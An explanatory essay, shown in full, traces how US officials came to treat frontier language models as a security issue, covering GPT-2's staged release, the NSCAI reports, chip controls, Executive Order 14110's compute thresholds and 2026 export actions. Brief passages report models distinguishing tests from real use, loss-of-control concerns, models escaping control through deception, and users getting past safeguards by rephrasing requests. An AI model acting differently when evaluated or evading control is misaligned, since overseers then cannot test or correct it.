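# How large language models became a national security question, and why governments were slow to act

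## Frontier language models and the powers governments have over them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time, by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the largest ones. People use them to draft letters, answer questions and write software, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

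In 2019 large language models interested mainly researchers. By the end of 2026 the US government had ordered a classified test of their cyber abilities and had forced one company to take two of them offline worldwide. Members of Congress had introduced a bill under which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, would examine the strongest models before release, but no federal law yet required such an examination. Binding rules came late or not at all partly because of how the models work and partly because of what a government may lawfully do to the companies that make them.

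### How developers build and release a model

The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. Software sets the weights automatically during training. It feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, has it predict the next "token" (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, remark on how many abilities this simple exercise produces, including translation, summarizing, multi-step reasoning and writing computer code.

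The first round of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. A second round, post-training, rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes bad ones, and developers use it to make the model less likely to comply with dangerous requests. Engineers then add filters, web access and other software to turn the model into a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model used in the product ChatGPT. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

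A developer can release a model in two ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers send their text there, so the developer can watch for abuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and alter them. Nobody can recall the model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

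Developers also keep retraining a model after its release and connecting it to new tools and databases, so a test describes the model only as it stood on one date. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This weakens any rule that selects models by the computation used in their initial training.

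The same general training serves ordinary and dangerous uses. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital's technician or an intruder, and the two may type nearly the same request. Developers can remove some hazardous material from the training text and block some questions, but users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

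### Four security concerns

Officials' most common concern is misuse for cyberattacks or weapons, and the evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act as well as answer) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also find that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use such systems. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is still uncertain. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that a novice could build one, because nobody knows how much the practical difficulties of laboratory work would still prevent it.

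Theft by a rival state is a separate worry. Weights are a computer file, and a thief who copies it gets what the developer spent so much to build and can remove the safeguards. A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot make the weaker model better than the stronger one, but it narrows the gap.

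Governments also depend on private suppliers. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), many readers thought this was aimed at Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The NSA reportedly kept its access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos anyway, under a waiver. A government that is punishing a supplier but still needs its product has limited power to threaten it. Governments depend on these companies for information too. A May 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that the companies learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse.

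Loss of control, finally, means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but their evidence was published before December 2025 and so doesn't cover the agent intrusions of July 2026. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means testing could miss a dangerous ability.

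Some of these concerns lead to conflicting policies. Limiting access to a model helps protect it from theft, but outsiders need access to test it for misuse. Dependence pushes a government to adopt models quickly, even though the fear of losing control is a reason to delay.

### Why nuclear weapons are a poor precedent

People who want governments to do more about AI often compare it to the atomic bomb. The historian Philip Zelikow, who wrote a report on AI and national security with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others, makes the same comparison, but in a 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution he pointed to one critical difference. He said governments did the major work on nuclear energy and had the major capabilities, whereas private companies have the capabilities and skills in AI, and the government has to find a way to use them.

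The law also treats language models differently from nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data", and disclosing it without permission is illegal. The United States built the bomb in secret, owned it and classified it from the start. Language models were never a state secret, because companies built them with private money and sold them to the public. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI. American courts have treated computer code as protected speech in some cases, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that restricted the publication of encryption software. Model weights might get less protection because humans can't read them, but the question is open.

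Zelikow still takes one lesson from the nuclear case. When fission was discovered, governments made sure they were at the front of the research instead of banning it. He wants them to do the same with AI, so that they can evaluate its worst uses and prepare countermeasures. A government that starts outside the laboratory has to buy the knowledge this requires, ask for it or compel its disclosure.

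### The powers and who holds them

Governments have seven main instruments. The right-hand column gives the American holders.

| Power | How it works | Who holds it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and buying | The state pays for research or products and attaches conditions to the money | Congress votes the money; the Pentagon and other agencies sign the contracts |
| Testing | Government specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department; the NSA for classified cyber tests |
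| Disclosure duties | Developers must hand over test results or report incidents | Commerce, under a Korean War statute; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), through industry studies; Congress, by new law |
| Licensing | Nobody may train or release certain models without permission | No agency, unless Congress creates the power |
| Export control | A seller needs a license before a controlled item or technology reaches a foreign person | The Bureau of Industry and Security in Commerce |
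| Investment screening | Officials review foreign purchases of stakes in domestic companies; outbound screening covers domestic investors' purchases abroad | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, under Treasury regulations; the president can block a deal |
| Liability | Developers pay, or change their practices, after causing harm | Courts and the FTC; Congress can write new rules |

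*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, found that existing US laws do not give the government enough power to create a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Contract conditions bind only companies that want federal money, although the government could extend them to those companies' business partners. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and has made companies delete models built on illegally collected data, but it has little experience with weapons. Export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has already published, so open-weight models are largely exempt.

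The disclosure power comes from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. President Biden used it to make developers of especially large models tell the government about their training and safety tests, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). Officials had mostly used that provision for one-off surveys of defense industries, so a continuing duty to report was new, and Republicans questioned whether it was legal.

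Several agencies share the government's limited authority over frontier models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA's director to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA can issue binding directives on the defense of civilian federal networks, but it has no comparable power over AI developers. The order's provisions on models may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

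CAISI, the body dedicated to testing AI, is legally among the weakest. Congress has not formally authorized it, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Export controls turned out to give the government strong power over frontier models. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, Commerce wrote to Anthropic that the company needed a license before any foreign person could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that export rules cover technology as well as goods, and that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Officials can immediately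 impose a license requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, without the usual public consultation. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

The legal basis was plausible but untested. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company has "exported" anything when a person abroad types a question and a model replies. Rozenshtein thinks the weights themselves fit export law best. But a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, and it could shut out foreign employees whom Anthropic might need to fix the fault. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has only blunt tools and no standard way to evaluate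 a security risk before using one. I think the June episode supports him, at least on the second point.

Scholars of international relations call this kind of shift securitization. Officials begin to treat a matter as a threat to the state, which moves it to security agencies and justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. The term applies whether or not the threat is real. In the United States, the threshold for a covered model is classified, and the order to Anthropic arrived in a secret letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported. A government can act very fast this way, but companies may not know what the rules are. Dean Ball, the main writer of the administration's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the administration's approval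 requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

### What it means to be slow

An administration can stop a model in an afternoon, so whether it is slow depends on the kind of action. Governments can act in five ways. They can study models by funding research and running tests with the developers' consent. They can reach voluntary agreements, which no law enforces. They can require reporting, require testing before release, or take the power to block a release or stop a model already in use. Study takes money and skilled staff. The last three, which are compulsory, also need a legal basis, either a new statute or an old one that officials are willing to interpret broadly.

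A government's delay in using any of these powers runs from the date a credible public warning described the danger to the date the government's action took effect, not the date it was announced. The action was late if, in that time, developers released models for which they could not rule out the danger, or the harm occurred. Comparing the government with others that faced the same companies helps show whether it could have acted faster.

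By this test the American record is uneven. Biden's reporting duty came early, though it did not last. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Commerce was requiring reports by January 29, 2024, about fourteen months after ChatGPT's launch. Mandatory testing is late. Anderljung and colleagues argued for safety standards, reporting and possibly licensing in 2023, and by 2025 developers were releasing models for which they could not rule out biological risk. Yet the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA review compulsory, reached the House only on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the government would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30 more, and developers could deploy their models if it missed the deadline. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) show in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a federal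 duty to report incidents was also still a proposal on December 1.

So the United States stopped two models before it had any law requiring anyone to test them. Governments do not have to use the five kinds of action in order, and using one can change another. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, questions how voluntary that was, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

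Acting late was also not necessarily a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Mandatory testing illustrates the dilemma. If models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested, a testing law passed in 2023 might have led to the models it was meant to catch being certified as safe. But it might also have given officials three years of practice at detecting that behavior.

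## 2017 to 2022: attention on weapons and chips

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, American security officials mostly used "AI" to mean software that recognizes objects in pictures, guides weapons or monitors crowds. In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven to train software to identify people and vehicles in drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. The same year, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

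In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member advisory body. Eric Schmidt chaired it, Work was his deputy, and the other members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) named surveillance and swarming drones as signs of a new security environment. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) cited the recent war in which Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces with Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The commissioners also worried about Chinese investment in drone swarms that could threaten the US Navy. They wanted American intelligence agencies to have software that could sift through data, translate it and find connections that analysts might miss.

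This was a reasonable list for the time. Image recognition already worked well enough to use, and computers still wrote badly.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote noticeably better than earlier ones. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text that could write coherent paragraphs and do some translation and summarizing. OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller one because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and fraudulent emails. It also suggested that governments start measuring what such systems could do and how widely they were spreading.

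In May 2019 OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% the size of the full model and the next was about a quarter. The August version had 774 million parameters (weights), about half of the full model's 1,558 million. OpenAI expected to publish the full model within a few months, but said it could still change that plan if people misused the August version or because of a research partner's findings. Neither changed the plan, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

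The partners found reasons for concern. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged news articles written by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their ideology. But when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the earlier ones. Withholding the model had also delayed others for less time than OpenAI intended. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

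OpenAI concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. Its critics, who had accused it of seeking publicity from the start, concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle who was right, because GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be useful to propagandists, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and had not said that harm was certain. Still, many people remembered it as the company that had called a harmless program too dangerous to release, and anyone who wanted to dismiss a later warning from an AI developer could cite this example.

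It is hard to tell how much this affected officials. The commission put machine-written propaganda on its list of threats two years later, so they had not dismissed the idea. But they did not take up OpenAI's suggestion to measure what the models could do, which would have been useful whether or not GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

### What the commission said about language models

NSCAI published its final report in March 2021. It ran to 756 pages, according to VentureBeat. The report has whole chapters on autonomous weapons, intelligence, talent, intellectual property and microelectronics, but none of its 16 chapters is about language models. One sentence in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter that explains the technology, describes recent systems that write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose" and cites the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2.

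The commissioners came closest to the later debate in NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, which listed five threats: propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and AI-assisted biotechnology. They expected hostile states to send millions of people individually tailored messages instead of the same one. They proposed countering this with a 24-hour operations center, research on detecting fake media, and technical standards for proving where a picture or video came from. They saw cyberattacks as a separate problem, involving malware that changes its own form and software that learns by trial and error to find vulnerabilities, and did not connect them to programs that write text.

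NSCAI's commissioners wanted "red teams", groups of specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, mainly to protect the AI that the government itself relied on. None of the main recommendations in NSCAI's *Final Report* called for officials to test a private company's model before its release. The commissioners mostly asked for speed and money. They wanted the military ready to use AI by 2025, new schools and reserve corps for technical staff, chip manufacturing at least two generations ahead of China's, and $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026.

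Language models are also missing from the eleven research areas that NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) prioritized. The omission doesn't necessarily show neglect, because the commissioners chose areas that companies might not fund, and companies were already paying for language models. The list did include better ways to test AI systems and to predict and control their behavior. NSCAI also noted that the leading models were becoming more expensive, that a few companies were beginning to dominate the field and that commercial interests were determining its direction. It proposed giving universities and smaller firms public money and computing power so that they could keep up.

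Congress never came close to paying for this. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put federal spending on non-military AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, when the commission's plan called for $16 billion. Private AI investment in 2024 was more than $109 billion. So the dependence on private companies that the commissioners had warned about grew much deeper.

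In early 2021 nobody had shown a language model doing anything more alarming than writing text. This is a simpler explanation than self-interest for why the commission did not ask for rules on its own members' products, although their business ties also made such a request unlikely. Several commissioners worked for companies that sold AI and computing to the government, and two abstained on some matters over conflicts of interest.

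### The GPT-3 disinformation experiments

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI began offering it in June 2020 as a closed model through an online service.

In May 2021, two months after the commission's report, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most thorough early study of its use for propaganda. They called the model "autocomplete on steroids", Breaking Defense reported. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova gave it six jobs that a disinformation campaign needs done:

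- writing many short posts on one theme, such as denial of climate change
- developing a headline into a full story
- rewriting a news article to favor one side
- inventing material for a conspiracy theory
- writing messages to divide people by race or religion
- changing readers' opinions on a political question

GPT-3 did best at the short posts and needed little help with them. It wrote longer stories more reliably after the researchers trained it further. For the divisive messages and the persuasive ones, a person worked with the model and picked its best outputs.

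The researchers tested persuasion in a survey about withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. Respondents who read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by a person were about twice as likely to oppose the sanctions as those who read none. The survey recorded opinions immediately after reading, and nobody knows how long they lasted. Respondents also had to read the messages, whereas a real propagandist has to get people to notice them online.

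Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported researchers' main worry, that states could produce far more disinformation and that readers would struggle to recognize it. The researchers doubted that detecting machine-written text would solve the problem. They recommended targeting the fake accounts and networks that spread disinformation.

Congress had already authorized something similar in 2019, a center to counter foreign influence campaigns, and the commission had urged the intelligence agencies to use that authority. The agencies opened the center in September 2022, almost three years after Congress authorized it, even though they didn't need a new law or have to overcome an industry's resistance.

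### The chip controls of October 7, 2022

Two weeks later the Commerce Department took much stronger action against a different part of the AI industry, restricting the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. *High Technology Competition* describes how the rules extended to goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. A chip made in Taiwan could therefore need an American license. The affected products included Nvidia's A100 and H100, the chips developers were using to train the largest language models.

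The theory was that China could not build the most advanced military AI without huge numbers of these chips, and could not make the chips without foreign machinery. American companies designed the best chips, and American, Dutch and Japanese companies made most of the machinery. Software had no comparable bottleneck because anyone could copy it.

The analyst Gregory Allen (2023), who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, called the rules a reversal of nearly three decades of American policy. Earlier controls had depended largely on who the Chinese buyer was and what the buyer would do with the product. Even where the government required licenses for all Chinese buyers, it approved most applications, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. The new rules treated the whole country as the risk, on the reasoning that officials could not prevent a chip sold to a Chinese company from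 reaching the army. The goal had also changed. The commission had asked for a lead of two generations, but eighteen months later, on September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

Commerce told Nvidia in an "is informed" letter on August 26 that it needed a license to sell the two chips to China, and it published the full rules six weeks later. Commerce used the same kind of letter against Anthropic in 2026. Preparing the controls had taken longer than those six weeks. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* had already asked for controls on chipmaking equipment, together with the Netherlands and Japan.

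Existing legal authority explains part of the speed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let Commerce write the rules without asking Congress, and export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. But the same law also told Commerce to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed controls, and the commission complained that after more than two years Commerce had not identified one. Other countries' experience also suggests that legal authority was not enough. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) found that American allies often lacked tools such as the foreign direct product rule but could generally have imposed some chip controls of their own. Japan and the Netherlands announced theirs only in 2023, after American pressure.

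The government imposed the rules even though important American companies stood to lose from them. Nvidia warned investors that the August letter put about $400 million of sales in a single quarter at risk. China is the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment, and CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the restrictions have pushed Chinese factories to replace American tools, which costs American toolmakers money they would have spent on research. Companies developing language models in the United States were not among the losers, because they could still buy every chip they wanted while their Chinese competitors could not.

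The best explanation for the chip controls seems to be that they had a foreign target. Both parties in Congress wanted to be tough on China, and officials could describe the lost sales as necessary to keep advanced weapons from a rival army. They could not have justified a rule on how OpenAI tested its models that way, and in 2022 they had no obvious statute to base one on. The chip controls were also harder to maintain than to impose. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a slightly slower chip, and Washington later allowed some advanced sales again.

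### On the eve of ChatGPT

In November 2022, the US government had a policy on the hardware used to train language models but hardly any policy on the models themselves. Officials saw AI as a contest with China over chips, talent and weapons, and machine-written text as a propaganda problem. The European Union had proposed a law on AI in April 2021, but its first draft classified systems by their intended use and had no category for a model with hundreds of uses.

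Such models already existed, and researchers had been calling them "foundation models" since 2021. By the summer of 2022 GitHub was selling a programming assistant based on a descendant of GPT-3, which showed that a program that predicted text could also write software.

Officials had been warned about a narrower set of dangers from language models than those that concerned them in 2026. OpenAI and the Georgetown researchers had mainly warned about text, and a workshop of 30 specialists in October 2021 was also about propaganda. So it would be unfair to blame officials for not preparing in 2021 for models that could break into computer networks. Even the commission's former leaders changed their view only afterwards. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, later called language models "a step change in AI's capabilities" in a report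 on the technology's promise and dangers.

Acting on OpenAI's 2019 suggestion, by contrast, did not require anyone to predict which danger would come first. A small government team could have tested each new model and tracked progress from writing paragraphs to writing propaganda and then working software, but no American agency had that job when ChatGPT opened to the public.

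## 2023 and 2024: voluntary commitments and the first reporting rule

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to consider regulating his company. He suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for models above a certain level of capability, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

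Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and he proposed an agency that could grant licenses for AI models and take them away. Altman agreed. So did Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, who also wanted independent scientists to examine models before their wide release, as in a clinical trial. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

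Several senators said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. But they worried about many different things, including false election information, songwriters' copyright, local newspapers and privacy. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, read out an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Graham gave Altman one minute on military uses and used it to ask about drones that choose their own targets.

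In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a plan for an independent licensing body. Congress never enacted it.

### The commitments of July 2023

The White House could not create a licensing agency by itself, so it asked AI companies for promises. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the main ones: more security testing, protection of model weights, a way to mark AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what each system could and could not do.

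The companies also promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models. The commitment covered national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). This was a change from 2021, when the national security commission had wanted such tests mainly for the government's own AI.

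The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. They set no deadlines or pass marks, and no agency checked whether the companies kept them. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on September 12. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

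*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their promises, based on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half of the possible points. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but most companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether those companies had kept the promise that mattered most for preventing theft by a rival state. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was poor, since it may have good reasons not to disclose the details.

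### The Senate's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine private "AI Insight Forums".

More than 65 senators came to the first AI Insight Forum, where they could listen to Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others but not ask questions. Union leaders and civil rights groups also attended, though about 60% of the guests came from prominent technology companies (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the companies could lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*). When Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in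 regulating AI, every guest raised a hand.

This agreement did not cover what the role should be. The second forum, on innovation, included the investors Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins and Steve Case of Revolution. The week before, Andreessen had published a manifesto that seemed to Miller to equate AI regulation with murder. Industry guests spent much of the meeting asking for federal research money.

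Two more investors, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng of AI Fund, attended the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks. Schumer gave each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to estimate the probability of disaster from an AI as capable as a person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* calls fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Russell's account suggests that financial interest influenced the answers, but he had signed a petition to pause the training of the strongest models, and people who think AI is safe are presumably more willing to invest in it. The forum also discussed the opposite suspicion, that companies such as OpenAI exaggerated the danger so that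 regulation would keep out competitors. Participants told Miller that the group quickly rejected it.

The last forum, on national security, had 21 guests. Most came from technology or defense companies, and only three represented civil liberties groups or a union. The guests discussed competition with China, security clearances, and how the Pentagon could buy more AI. So the forum was mainly about how to use the technology, although the forum on risk that same morning had covered biological weapons.

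Axios (2023) reported that participants hoped the forums would lead to serious legislative work in 2024. In May 2024 the four hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a "roadmap" based on the views of more than 150 experts. They endorsed the $32 billion a year for non-military AI research that the national security commission had wanted. They were much more cautious about testing, and left committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". They also asked committees to consider when a model would be so dangerous in an enemy's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data.

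Some congressional committees wrote bills. One, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given the government's new testing institute a basis in law, but the full Senate never voted on it. By the end of 2024, Congress had passed no law requiring developers of frontier models to test them or report on them.

### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, before the forums had finished. The order gave dozens of tasks to federal agencies, and only a small part of it placed duties on the companies developing frontier models.

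For that part he relied on his power under the Defense Production Act to collect information from industry. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register (2023) has the full definition. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, learned from broad data and could serve many purposes. It also performed well, or could easily be altered to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

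- making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically across many targets
- escaping human control through deception

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

Developers had to keep the government informed about current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the weights and how they guarded them, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and any steps they had taken to make the model safer.

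The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The rule did not require companies to run such tests, and it gave officials no power to delay a release if the results were bad. The maximum fine for deliberately ignoring a request under the statute was $10,000, a small sum for a large company, although a court could also impose up to a year in prison.

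Commerce needed a simple way to decide who had to report. The order set a temporary compute threshold that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

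Engineers can estimate the computation for a language model before they train it:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic inside the network. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

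6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens the result would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the developer would not have to report.

In October 2023, no known model had been trained with enough computation to reach the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model it released in July 2024. Officials had aimed the rule at the next generation of models, which gave them a chance to learn about a model while it was still in training.

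### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, small firms know they are exempt, and nobody has to agree first on how to measure danger. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it became less reliable while the order was in force.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which it said performed about as well as leading American models. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The formula leaves out the computation a model does before it answers, which OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, used to solve harder problems.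 Distilled models can also stay under the threshold, because most of the computation went into the stronger model they learn from.

A small model specialized in proteins or viruses might be more useful to someone making a weapon than a huge chatbot. The order therefore set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, but it had no equivalent for small models designed for hacking.

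These are reasons not to use computation to decide whether a model is safe. They matter less when computation only determines which developers must report to the government, because a mistake then means some unnecessary paperwork for a harmless developer. The order directed the Commerce Department to replace the threshold with better technical conditions and keep them updated. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but kept the 10^26 threshold.

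### California's SB 1047

California's legislature used the same figure in Senate Bill 1047, which had stronger duties. The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. They would also have had to be able to shut down models under their direct control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The state attorney general could have sued if a model caused mass casualties or comparable damage because its developer had broken the law.

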